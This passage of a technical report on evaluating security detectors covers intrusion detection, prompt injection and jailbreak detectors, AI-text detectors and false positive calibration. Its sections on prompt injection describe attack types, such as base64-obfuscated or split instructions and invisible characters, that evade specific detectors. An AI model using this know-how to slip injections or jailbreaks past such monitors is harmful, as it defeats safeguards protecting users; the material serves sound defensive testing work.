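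Some of the averages come from runs that differed widely. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. Random forest caught more than 80% of port scans in two runs and less than 26% in the other three. The botnet and website tests used only 221 and 32 flows per run, so Zaro draws no conclusions about those two families. The gap is still 24 to 66 points when the average excludes them.

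A weak attack could have created this gap by making the detectors look more robust than they are. Zaro ruled this out for the two tree-based detectors with an exact search on up to 200 flows per family in each run. The search expresses the decision trees and the attacker's limits as equations and inequalities, and a solver then either finds an evasive version of the flow or proves that none exists. At a budget of 0.2, it proved that at least 99.8% of the flows had no version that would evade random forest, and the figure for XGBoost rounds to 100.0%. These detectors are therefore robust to the permitted changes, but they still miss many new attacks.

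There is no such proof for the neural networks, so their true robustness may be lower than the table shows. Their robustness also depends heavily on the attacker's budget. At a budget of 0.5, which lets the attacker change a typical feature by a factor of about five, an attack that only queried the detector's scores reduced the 1D-CNN's detection rate to 18.7% and the FT-Transformer's to 66.7%.

Zaro repeated the comparison in two other ways, both without the FT-Transformer. One used the earliest 70% of each family's flows for training and the rest for testing. The other used a second traffic dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three random seeds instead of five.

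| Test | Attacks | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-ordered split | Known, altered | 98.5% | 98.2% | 80.3% |
| | New family | 69.6% | 37.2% | 18.2% |
| Second dataset | Known, altered | 99.8% | 99.1% | 96.3% |
| | New family | 83.3% | 71.0% | 28.5% |

The gap appears each time, but its size varies. XGBoost caught 4.2% of password guessing in the first dataset when that family was new to it, and all of it in the second. (In the time-ordered test, the false positive rate also rose to between 1.4% and 1.6%, so those detection rates are slightly flattering.)

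Two detectors that were designed to find anything unusual, and learned only from benign traffic, caught only 10.5% and 4.6% of the attacks on average. Benign traffic contains many odd flows, and at a false positive rate of 1%, an attack must look stranger than almost all of them to set off an alarm.

The study's main weakness is that its attacks change numbers and never produce network packets. Most of the altered flows were inconsistent, for example because bytes per second did not equal bytes divided by duration. Zaro reran most of the attacks with these quantities recalculated, and the gap was still 24 to 70 points, but even a consistent flow may be impossible to produce on a real network. The study covers two datasets and fairly small neural networks. It does not test adversarial training, so it does not show whether hardening a detector would widen or narrow the gap.

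### How close a new attack is to the old ones

Suppose a detector flags any connection that sends more than 1,000 packets a second, and it was trained only on attacks that were floods of 10,000 packets a second. An attacker who can only halve the flood's rate will still send 5,000, so the detector's robustness to floods at that budget is 100%. But it will never flag a password-guessing attack that sends ten packets a second.

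A robustness test checks whether the detector catches every version of a known attack x in the set A(x) defined earlier. A new attack z usually lies outside A(x) for every known x, so the test does not measure its score s(z). The detector may still catch z if z's features resemble those of known attacks. All four of Zaro's detectors caught DDoS attacks without training on them, probably because they resemble the DoS attacks in the training data.

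*From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2021) measured how closely a new kind of attack resembled the training data by calculating how far apart their values were for each feature. When the distances were small, detectors caught the new attack almost as often as if they had trained on it.

However, how similar two attack classes are also depends on the detector. Zaro's neural networks caught every DDoS flow after training on DoS, but only about 4% of DoS flows after training on DDoS. The tree-based detectors caught nearly all flows in both cases. DoS attacks may be more varied, so that training on them covers DDoS but not the reverse, though this would not explain why the tree-based detectors did so much better on DoS flows.

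Detectors can sometimes catch attack families they were not trained on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract the hidden instructions that a developer gives an AI system. When the researchers left one of four attack families out of training, the detector still caught at least 99.9% of those attacks, with no false positives. *BASIS* (2026) found that small classifiers trained on one of six types of prompt injection also worked on the other five. The families in each study share a goal, and probably much of their form, so they may be more alike than a port scan and a flood. A developer therefore has to test a detector on new families instead of assuming that it will catch or miss them.

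### Prompt injection with three attack types withheld

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) reports mixed results on a more demanding test of prompt injection. The test uses 5,441 generated prompts, most of which combine a task, such as summarising, with a quoted document and an inserted instruction. Malicious and benign instructions both appear inside the document and after it. Words common in attacks, such as "ignore", also appear in benign prompts, so a classifier cannot rely only on an instruction's position or a few telltale words.

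Akhi trained a classifier based on DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model, and withheld three types of attack from training. Obfuscation hides the instruction in an encoding such as base64 or writes it backwards. Payload splitting cuts the instruction into pieces that the AI system has to join. The third type consists of attacks in languages other than English. The classifier's accuracy was 100% on a held-back random tenth of the training data, where every type of attack had also appeared in training. On the test with the withheld types, its accuracy was 75.5%, where labelling every prompt malicious would have scored 66.0%.

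| Attack type | In training? | Test prompts | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction inside the document | Yes | 190 | 100% |
| Instruction after the document | Yes | 133 | 100% |
| Payload splitting | No | 180 | 88.1% |
| Other languages | No | 8 | 75.0% |
| Obfuscation | No | 300 | 18.2% |

All the missed attacks belonged to the withheld types, but the classifier detected split instructions far better than encoded ones. The false positive rate was about 6%. Akhi used the standard cut-off of 0.5 rather than choosing one to give a particular false positive rate, so these results cannot show how well the classifier would detect attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

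Using more of the training data or a larger model did not consistently help. Adding 24 examples, 15 obfuscated and 9 split, raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on the remaining attacks of those two types plus the benign prompts. Adding 48 or 120 examples brought no further gain.

Akhi then tried 200 prompts in formats that were not in the dataset, such as binary code and instructions split across the fields of a data file. Half of the prompts contained harmless instructions.

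| Share of prompts flagged | Before adding 24 examples | After |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded, malicious | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Encoded, harmless | 8.0% | 90.7% |
| Split, malicious | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Split, harmless | 23.3% | 64.7% |

The classifier had largely learned to flag encoded text regardless of its content, because the training data contained no harmless encoded prompts. ProtectAI v2, a publicly available detector, has a similar fault: it caught all 300 obfuscated attacks in the main test but flagged 88% of the harmless encoded prompts in this one. Both detectors would have scored very well on a test with only malicious encoded prompts.

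### When benign inputs change too

Most robustness tests alter only the malicious inputs and measure the false positive rate on benign inputs in their original form. But people also run their own writing through grammar checkers, reformat it, or paste in text that contains invisible characters. A detector can therefore have a false positive rate of 1% in the test and a much higher one on altered benign inputs.

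In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) measured the robustness of nine detectors of AI-written text. Their main experiment used 1,440 human and 720 AI texts from the RAID benchmark and made the same eleven kinds of alteration to both, which they call two-sided evaluation. They used half of the unaltered human texts to set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of them, and the other half to check that threshold.

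One alteration inserts zero-width characters, which are invisible on the page but change the tokens the detector reads. At its threshold, Binoculars flagged 6 of 720 unaltered human texts. After the alteration, it flagged 886 of 1,440. The table also shows results for four other detectors.

| Detector | AI texts flagged, unaltered | AI texts flagged, altered | Human texts flagged, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
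| Binoculars | 74% | 80% | 62% |
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 95% | 98% |
| Log-rank | 23% | 79% | 81% |
| Lastde | 41% | 22% | 10% |
| RADAR | 24% | 0% | 0% |

The invisible characters raise the first three detectors' scores for human texts as well as AI texts, and log-likelihood and log-rank flag a larger share of the human texts than of the AI texts. A test that altered only the AI texts would therefore make the characters appear to improve these three detectors.

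The AUC can be just as misleading. Let H and M be a random human text and a random AI text, and let H′ and M′ be altered ones. A one-sided test and a two-sided test then measure different things:

one-sided AUC = Pr[s(M′) > s(H)]

two-sided AUC = Pr[s(M′) > s(H′)]

A detector that only looks for invisible characters would have a one-sided AUC of 1, because every altered AI text contains them and no unaltered human text does. Its two-sided AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing (counting ties as half). The log-likelihood detector came close to this pattern, with an AUC of 0.752 on unaltered texts, 0.996 in the one-sided test and 0.576 in the two-sided test.

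Shill and Nandi repeated the study on a second collection of texts, DetectRL, where the log-likelihood and log-rank detectors flagged every human text with invisible characters. Across both collections, the one-sided AUC was higher than on unaltered texts in 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and alteration, but no combination showed a statistically significant gain in the two-sided test.

This also casts doubt on earlier evidence that Binoculars is robust. Li and colleagues found that it caught 99.1% of AI texts with invisible spaces between the letters, but the spaces themselves may account for much of that figure.

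A better language model does not necessarily make a detector more robust. Fast-DetectGPT, another detector, was better at telling unaltered human and AI texts apart when it used the Falcon-7B models instead of GPT-Neo. But with Falcon-7B, it flagged 99.9% of human texts containing invisible characters as AI-written, compared with 2% with GPT-Neo.

The study does not measure how often human writing contains so many invisible characters, so its results cannot be used to estimate how many people would face false accusations. Deleting the characters is also an easy fix. When Shill and Nandi did this before scoring, log-likelihood's false positive rate fell from 98.5% to 1.0%. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms, by contrast, reduced Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30% without raising its false positive rate, and no simple cleaning step can undo the substitutions.

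Binoculars flagged 14% of human texts as machine-generated after a language model had paraphrased them. Whether these flags are false positives depends on whether the user wants to know who had the ideas or who produced the wording.

### Attackers who want false alarms

In an availability attack, the false alarms are deliberate. The attacker may want to get a rival's messages blocked or to make staff stop trusting the detector. The natural measure is a worst-case false positive rate. For a benign input x, let A(x) be the versions that the attacker can produce:

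worst-case FPR = Pr[s(x′) > t for at least one x′ in A(x)]

Robustness to evasion requires the detector to flag every permitted version of a malicious input, but when the attacker wants a benign input flagged, a single flagged version counts against the detector. Protecting against evasion can make this second problem worse. The monotone detectors described earlier never lower a score when an attacker adds features. This makes it easier to get a benign app flagged by adding suspicious features, because the app's benign features can't offset them.

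Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, studied a website where one model classifies posts and another warns a human moderator when someone seems to have altered a post to fool the classifier. RedHerring adds words that set off the warning while the classifier's answer stays correct, so the moderator sees a warning with no apparent cause. The attacker can query both models and see their scores.

Rusert tested three warning systems against the RedHerring attack, using news articles and film reviews. The share of texts flagged rose by an average of 39 points for two of the systems and 62 points for the third. Whether these were false alarms is debatable, because the attack had altered the texts but had not fooled the classifier. In a small study, the majority judgment of three people agreed with the warning system on 41% of RedHerring texts, 67% of texts from an ordinary attack and 87% of unaltered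 texts.

Rusert's proposed defence ignores a warning when the classifier is very confident. On news articles, this raised one system's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, but lowered its detection rate for ordinary attacks from 96.8% to 88.9%. Someone who tested only one of these attacks would have seen only the improvement or only the loss.

### Attackers with several acceptable outcomes

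Researchers usually measure whether an attacker can cause any error, or one particular error. But when a system sorts inputs into more than two classes, the attacker may be satisfied with any of several specific errors. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023), in *Group-based Robustness*, propose a measure for this case. The tester lists the pairs of true class and wrong class that would serve the attacker. Group-based robustness is the probability that the attacker causes none of these errors.

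The paper's main example is an attacker who wants self-driving cars to brake suddenly. The attacker could do this by altering a speed-limit sign so that the car reads it as a stop sign, a no-entry sign or a much lower limit. Making the car read 100 as 120 would count as an error in the usual test but would not help this attacker.

Lin and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of 12 kinds of traffic-sign classifier, differing only in their random starting weights. Within each kind, group-based robustness correlated at most weakly with accuracy and with both of the usual robustness measures. Models with almost the same scores on those measures could differ considerably in how well they resisted this attacker.

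The same approach would suit an antivirus product that blocks ransomware and spyware but only logs adware. A ransomware author succeeds if the product labels the file benign or adware, but gains nothing if it labels the file spyware, because the product blocks spyware too.

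## Setting, checking and matching the false positive rate

A detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold, because a detector that flags everything catches every attack. The false positive rate is also easy to get wrong.

### Why 0.5 is not a neutral threshold

Many detectors give scores between 0 and 1, so 0.5 looks like a natural cut-off. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, the paper behind the benchmark of AI-written texts mentioned earlier, checked how much human writing such a choice would flag. They ran eight open detectors on 14,971 human texts, with these false positive rates at four thresholds:

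| Detector | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 100% | 99.3% | 21.0% | 0.05% |
| LLMDet | 97.9% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 75.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 47.3% | 23.2% | 13.1% | 1.70% |
| RoBERTa-base (trained on ChatGPT text) | 21.6% | 15.8% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| RoBERTa-base (trained on GPT-2 text) | 8.71% | 6.59% | 5.18% | 3.38% |
| RADAR | 7.48% | 3.48% | 2.17% | 1.23% |
| RoBERTa-large (trained on GPT-2 text) | 6.14% | 2.91% | 1.46% | 0.25% |
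| Binoculars | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These detectors' scores are on different scales, so this does not make Binoculars the best or GLTR the worst. Depending on the type of text, a false positive rate of 5% required a threshold between 0.73 and 0.86 for GLTR and between 0.08 and 0.10 for Binoculars. For RADAR, the right threshold was 0.016 on recipes and 0.997 on film reviews, so no single setting would suit a website that hosts both. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) reprints the table as a warning about thresholds that developers neither calibrate nor disclose.

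The original table also lists four commercial detectors, all with false positive rates below 2% at every threshold, but these rows conflict with another part of the paper. According to the table, ZeroGPT flags 0.9% of human texts at a threshold of 0.95. When Dugan and colleagues searched for thresholds that would give a 5% rate, ZeroGPT still flagged 29% of news articles, 48% of Wikipedia passages and 52% of recipes at a threshold of 1.0. Those flagged texts alone make up about 17% of the whole collection. The two figures cannot both be right, so the commercial rows are best ignored.

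### Choosing a threshold and freezing it

A tester who wants a particular false positive rate has to find the threshold that produces it:

1. Collect benign inputs like those the detector will meet in use, and keep them out of its training data. Divide them at random into a calibration set and a test set, with inputs from the same person or incident on the same side.
2. Score the calibration set and put the threshold at the quantile that matches the target. With 10,000 inputs and a target of 1%, this is the 101st highest score, which leaves 100 inputs above it.
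3. Freeze the threshold.
4. Measure the false positive rate on the test set, then the detection rate on fresh malicious inputs, both unaltered and attacked.

In symbols, with C for the calibration set and α for the target:

t = the (1 − α) quantile of s(x) over all x in C

The false positive rate from step 4 is the one to report, next to the target. The two-sided tests by Shill and Nandi had a target of 1%, and the average rates on fresh human texts were 1.1% in one collection and 0.9% in the other.

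Freezing the threshold matters most when the tester moves on to attacked inputs. Shill and Nandi point out that the DetectRL benchmark's developers used the evaluation data to pick a new threshold for every condition. If an attack raised the scores of human texts, the threshold would rise too, and the results would not show the extra false positives that a frozen threshold would have produced.

The threshold must also be calibrated on the same unit that the detector flags. Some prompt injection detectors split a long document into overlapping windows and flag the document if any window scores too high. With a false positive rate of p per window and N independent windows, the rate per document is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which proposes a detector of this kind, calculates that for a 2,000-word document split into 402 windows, a rate of 1% per window becomes 98% per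 document. To keep the document rate at 1%, the window rate would have to be about 0.0025%. Overlapping windows are not independent, so it is simpler to calibrate on the highest window score from each benign document.

### Why the test set must not choose the threshold

A common shortcut is to plot detection rate against false positive rate on the test set and read off the detection rate at a false positive rate of, say, 0.1%. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) describes this as accepted practice in malware research but calls it invalid, because nobody has the test set when they choose a threshold for real use. Evaluating the whole curve on test data is fine. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, used the shortcut to compare fifteen prompt injection detectors, and concedes that it favours them. The malware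 study *RS-Del* (2023) set its false positive rate on the test set in some experiments and on separate validation data in others, so its results are not all directly comparable.

The shortcut can make a detector look much better than it is when the target rate is low. Suppose a tester has 1,000 benign files and wants a false positive rate of 0.1%. They set the threshold at the second-highest score, so that exactly one file is above it, and report 0.1%. They would have reported 0.1% for any detector, because they chose the threshold to produce that figure. On new files from the same source, the expected rate is 0.2%, and there is a 74% chance that the true rate is above 0.1%. The reported detection rate is usually too high as well, because the threshold is too low for the target.

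Even with a separate calibration set, the plain quantile often misses its target. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 points, half of which were benign on average. On each dataset, they set a threshold to keep the false positive rate at or below 5%. Because they had generated the data, they could calculate the true rate, which was above 5% for about half of the thresholds. Cross-validation did no better. With separate test data, the miss at least shows up in the results.

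A user who needs the rate to stay below a limit has to leave a margin. Tong and colleagues calculate how large it should be. If the threshold leaves m of the n calibration inputs above it, then

Pr[true FPR > α] ≤ Pr[at most m false alarms in n inputs when the true FPR is exactly α]

The right-hand side is an ordinary binomial probability. The user picks the largest m that keeps it at or below 5%. The formula gives these limits:

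| Benign inputs | Target FPR | False alarms allowed by the plain quantile | False alarms allowed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | Not possible |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 4 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3 | 0 |

### How many benign inputs a small rate needs

With 1,000 benign inputs, no threshold can guarantee a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower, because a detector that raises no false alarms on them could easily have a higher rate. If the true rate is F, the chance of no false alarms in n independent benign inputs is (1 − F)^n, or roughly e^(−nF), which falls to 5% when nF is about 3. So if a detector raises no false alarms on n benign inputs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 inputs.

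Supporting a claimed false positive rate of 1% takes about 300 benign inputs with no false alarms. A claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000, and a claim of 0.01% takes about 30,000. If one false alarm occurs, the 0.1% claim takes about 4,700 inputs.

Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of tasks for AI agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without any attacker or language model, so every output was certain to be benign. At its default threshold, the detector Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 AgentDojo outputs. By the 3/n rule, this result supports an upper limit of 0.9% on the false positive rate. The detector flagged 0.7% of the 1,533 τ-bench outputs, which is within that limit. But the 0.9% limit is optimistic, because the 339 outputs come from only 97 tasks and outputs from the same task tend to be alike. Counting each task as one independent case raises the limit to about 3%.

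Testing more inputs does not help if they are the wrong kind. In the same study, ProtectAI v2, another of the detectors, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench outputs. Some detectors wrongly flagged an output confirming that a password had been updated.

### Two detectors that swap places

Fixing the false positive rate settles how to compare two detectors, but the winner can depend on the rate. Suppose two malware detectors perform like this:

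| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at 1% FPR | 95% | 90% |
| Detection rate at 0.01% FPR | 60% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.973 | 0.949 |

The organisation from the first section scans a million files a day, 1,000 of them malicious. At a false positive rate of 1%, it gets about 9,990 false alarms a day with either detector, and A catches 50 more malicious files than B. At 0.01%, it gets about 100 false alarms a day, and B catches 200 more malicious files than A. A company with automated follow-up might reasonably prefer A, while one with two analysts needs B.

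The AUC favours A for both companies. B's large advantage at 0.01% barely affects the AUC, which gives very little weight to low false positive rates. The values in the table assume straight lines between the known points, from 0% detection at 0% FPR to 100% detection at 100% FPR.

Real detectors can also change rank when the target false positive rate changes. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that read a language model's internal activations to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make the model break its safety rules. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored benign and malicious examples. Another, a linear probe, is a simple classifier trained on the activations. On Llama-3-8B, averaged over twelve families of jailbreak, MTK caught 74.2% of jailbreaks at a target false positive rate of 5%, and the probe caught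 68.3%. At a target of 1%, MTK caught 17.4% and the probe caught 41.6%. MTK had the higher AUC, 0.962 against 0.938.

Shill and Nandi report a starker case, in which RADAR had a higher AUC than Binoculars on unaltered texts (0.874 against 0.854) but caught 24% of the AI texts at a false positive rate of 1%, while Binoculars caught 74%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) likewise reports that the models with the best ranking scores were not always the best at low false positive rates.

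A small change in the false positive rate can also change the detection rate sharply. In one family of attacks, which add a suffix to a harmful request, MTK caught 11.4% of attacks on Llama-2-7B at a measured false positive rate of 5.4%. When Tehabsim and colleagues lowered the threshold until the false positive rate was 7.6%, MTK caught all of them, because the attacks had nearly identical scores just below the original threshold. Two laboratories testing the same detector at about 5% and about 8% would therefore reach opposite conclusions about how well it works against this family.

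### When the benign inputs come from somewhere else

Researchers often calibrate on a tidy public dataset because real traffic is private. To measure how this affects the false positive rate, Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied them to prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. MTK's false positive rate on the real prompts ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. They also tested five detectors on four language models with a second collection of real prompts, and the false positive rate was above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations.

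The small calibration set explains some of this. With 200 prompts, a rate of up to about 9% could arise by chance, but most results were higher. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of real prompts gave lower false positive rates, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. MTK also uses other Dolly prompts as stored benign examples, which probably made the Dolly prompts in the calibration set look unusually harmless.

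When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated on real prompts, MTK's false positive rate on Llama-2 fell from 23.6% to 5.4%, and its average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. A developer who had only the Dolly prompts could honestly have advertised 96.5% detection at a 5% false positive rate.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tests three released prompt injection detectors, ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold for a 1% false positive rate on 399 benign prompts from a public dataset by the company deepset, then left it unchanged for tests on several new sources. In two of these tests, the injection was at the end of an email or table. "Harmful" injections inserted scams or misinformation, while "hijack" injections changed the form of the AI system's answer, for example by making it reply in code or emoji. The last test used NotInject,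 a set of harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks.

Each cell gives the false positive rate, then the detection rate:

| Test inputs | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset prompts (used to set the threshold) | 1.0% / 45.2% | 1.0% / 46.8% | 1.0% / 16.3% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 1.3% / 86.4% | 16.6% / 99.0% | 19.6% / 91.7% |
| Documents, harmful injection | 39.7% / 35.0% | 14.5% / 78.3% | 2.7% / 10.0% |
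| Documents, hijack injection | 39.7% / 30.7% | 14.5% / 30.7% | 2.7% / 3.3% |
| NotInject | 46.0% / – | 19.2% / – | 13.0% / – |

The 1.0% in the top row doesn't show the false positive rate on new prompts, because Biswas measured it on the same prompts used to set each threshold. Only about four of those prompts scored above each threshold, so even on new prompts from deepset, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 2.5%.

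ProtectAI v2 did worse than chance, flagging a larger share of the clean documents than of the documents with injections. The 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 detected 78.3% of harmful injections. But when Biswas used the clean documents to set its threshold for an actual false positive rate of 1%, detection fell to 31.7% on harmful injections and 4.0% on hijack injections. Better calibration therefore fixed the false positives but could not make the detector useful for these documents.

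The choice of benign source also changes the share of a fixed set of attacks that a detector catches. With a threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate on the benign deepset prompts, ProtectAI v2 caught 45.2% of the deepset attacks. It caught 17.5% with the threshold that gave the same rate on the clean documents, and 4.6% with the one for NotInject.

Biswas also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model that answers whether an input contains an injection. With its threshold frozen in the same way, it missed 80.5% of the hijack injections, although its AUC on them was 0.909. Biswas attributes the misses to the threshold alone. The model's false positive rate on the clean documents was 0.1%, so a lower threshold could have caught more injections. But Biswas does not report how many it would have caught at a 1% false positive rate, and MTK shows that a high AUC does not guarantee a useful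 detection rate.

The study has only 60 harmful and 150 hijack injections, all from one collection of documents. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the attacks with the threshold fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty in the threshold. Thresholds can also drift as traffic from a single source changes, as they did slightly in Zaro's time-ordered test of intrusion detectors.

### Matching a detector to a product that returns only a verdict

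Someone comparing a research detector with a commercial product often cannot set the product's threshold, because the product returns only "malicious" or "benign". Such comparisons usually end up like the one in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which tuned the thresholds of its own prompt injection detectors but left the external ones at 0.5. It compared the two groups by AUC instead of detection rate, because a difference in detection rate "may reflect threshold placement rather than model capability".

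A matched comparison avoids this by adjusting the detector that can be adjusted. *SLIFER* (2024) gives an example from malware detection. Its developers had built a pipeline of several detectors that had a false positive rate of 6.7% on validation data, so they set every competing model's threshold to give 6.7% as well. The same method works for a product with a hidden threshold:

1. Run the product on a shared calibration set of benign inputs and count how many it flags.
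2. Set the research detector's threshold so that it flags the same number of those inputs, and freeze it.
3. Run both on fresh benign inputs and check that their false positive rates still agree. If they do not, report both rates and do not adjust the threshold again on the test data.
4. Run both on the same malicious inputs and compare their detection rates, with a confidence interval for the difference.

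Suppose the product flags 50 of 10,000 benign inputs, a false positive rate of 0.5%, and the tester sets the research detector to the same rate. Of 1,000 malicious inputs, both detectors catch 820, only the research detector catches another 80, only the product catches another 50, and both miss 50. The research detector's detection rate is therefore 90% and the product's is 87%. Because both detectors ran on the same inputs, the uncertainty in the difference depends on the 130 inputs where they disagree, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

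That interval is too narrow, because it treats the match as exact. With 50 false alarms in 10,000, the product's true rate could be from about 0.37% to 0.66%, and a different rate would have given the research detector a different threshold. The bootstrap can account for this. The tester redraws the benign and malicious inputs at random, with replacement, at least 1,000 times. For each redraw, they recount the product's false alarms, reset the research detector's threshold to match, and recalculate the difference. The new interval spans the middle 95% of the differences. Shill and Nandi likewise refitted the threshold in each of their 1,000 redraws.

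The tester cannot always match false positive rates exactly. If the product flags none of the 10,000 benign inputs, the tester knows only that its false positive rate is below about 0.03%, and needs more benign inputs to estimate it more precisely. A detector that gives many inputs the same score may also be unable to reach the target rate. ZeroGPT, for example, gave 29% of human news articles the maximum score. The tester then has to match the other detector to a rate that the detector with tied scores can reach.

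### What matching leaves unequal

The result holds only at the product's own false positive rate. If that rate is 0.5%, the comparison cannot show which detector would be better at 0.01%, where the order might reverse. Customers who can ask the vendor for a stricter setting would need a new test at that setting.

The tester also fits the research detector's threshold to the benign inputs in the comparison, while the vendor chose the product's threshold for its own customers. If those customers send different inputs, the product's false positive rate in the comparison may not be the one its vendor intended. Two detectors with the same overall rate can also wrongly flag different types of input. One detector's false positives might be mostly recipes and the other's mostly film reviews, in which case the second would be worse for a film website. Reporting the rate for each type of input would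 show this difference.

Matching thresholds does not equalise training data either. In Liu's study, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark at a 1% false positive rate, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, which Liu could discover because the developers had published the training data. A tester usually cannot find out whether a commercial product was trained on the test inputs or on others very like them.

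The two detectors may also face attackers of different strength. An attacker can download an open research detector and query it millions of times, but a vendor may limit queries to its product or block suspicious accounts. If the tester designs an attack using the research detector's scores and then runs the altered inputs through both detectors, the attack is adaptive only against the research detector. A fair test would give the attacker the same number of queries and the same feedback from each detector. If the product returns only verdicts, the tester would have to hide the research detector's scores from the attacker.

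## What a vendor's accuracy figure leaves out

A matched comparison requires access to the product and a shared set of inputs, but buyers often have only an advertisement. Even if the advertisement correctly claims, say, 98% accuracy, the buyer cannot work out from that figure how many attacks the product would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

### What 98% accuracy fixes

Let b be the share of malicious inputs in the vendor's test, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate. Then:

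accuracy = bD + (1 − b)(1 − F)

The first term is the malicious inputs that the detector flags, and the second is the benign inputs that it leaves alone. At 98% accuracy, the errors make up 2% of all the inputs in the test. They could all be missed attacks or all be false alarms, which gives two limits:

D ≥ 1 − 0.02/b

F ≤ 0.02/(1 − b)

| Malicious share of the test | Lowest possible detection rate | Highest possible FPR |
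|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 60% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 96% | 4% |
| 90% | 97.8% | 20% |

If 5% of test inputs are malicious, a detector that misses 40% of attacks and never raises a false alarm is 98% accurate. The same detector would be 80% accurate if half the inputs were malicious, so a vendor can change the figure by changing the mix.

Knowing the test's mix of malicious and benign files helps, but accuracy still doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. In an evenly split test, one detector could catch 96% of the malicious files with no false alarms, and another could catch all of them with a false positive rate of 4%. Both would be 98% accurate. At an organisation that scans a million files a day, 1,000 of them malicious, the first would miss 40 malicious files a day and the second would raise 39,960 false alarms.

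Sivesind and Winje give a milder example in their bachelor's thesis, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*. They built two detectors for which AI-written text takes the place of malicious inputs. On research abstracts, the one based on the language model RoBERTa was 98.2% accurate and the one based on Bloomz-3b 98.4%. They also published precision and detection rate, from which one can calculate the false positive rate if half the abstracts were AI-written. The RoBERTa detector missed 0.3% of the AI abstracts and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. The Bloomz detector missed 1.5% and wrongly flagged 1.7%. A journal that screened 10,000 human abstracts would wrongly flag about 330 with the first and 170 with the second.

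The higher a detector's accuracy, the less room there is for either of its error rates to be high. *How Much Should You Trust AI Detection Tools?* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy for its detector of AI-written text. If the test used equal numbers of human and AI texts, neither error rate could be above 0.04%. The claim may be close to the truth, since Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured error rates near zero for Pangram on their own texts. But the 0.04% limit applies only to the test that produced the accuracy figure, so the buyer also needs to know how the vendor ran that test.

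### Which threshold, and for whom

Vendors choose a threshold to suit their customers, and the best threshold for a customer may not give the highest accuracy. Suppose a detector of AI-written essays catches 98% of them at a false positive rate of 2%, or 80% at a rate of 0.1%. In a test with 1,000 essays of each kind, its accuracy is 98% at the first setting and about 90% at the second. Suppose also that a university considers a false accusation 20 times as bad as a missed essay. The first setting gives 20 misses and 20 false accusations, which together are as bad as 420 misses. The second gives 200 misses and one false accusation, which are as bad as 220 misses, so the university should prefer it despite its lower accuracy.

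Turnitin, whose software checks student work for plagiarism and AI writing, similarly aims to keep its false positive rate below 1% and accepts that it will miss some AI text as a result. When it labels 50% of a document as AI-written, the true share could be as high as 65%. Turnitin gives customers who ask about accuracy its false positive rate but no detection rate.

A vendor's 98% may be the confidence required to flag a text rather than the detector's accuracy. When Turnitin launched its detector, its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, said that it flagged text only when "98 percent sure", according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool*. A detector could meet that requirement and still miss most AI text.

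Confidence also depends on the base rate. Suppose a detector reports a 98% chance that a text is AI-written, assuming that half of all texts are. Those are odds of 49 to 1. If only one text in 20 is AI-written, the odds fall to 49 to 19, or a 72% chance.

### What counts as one case

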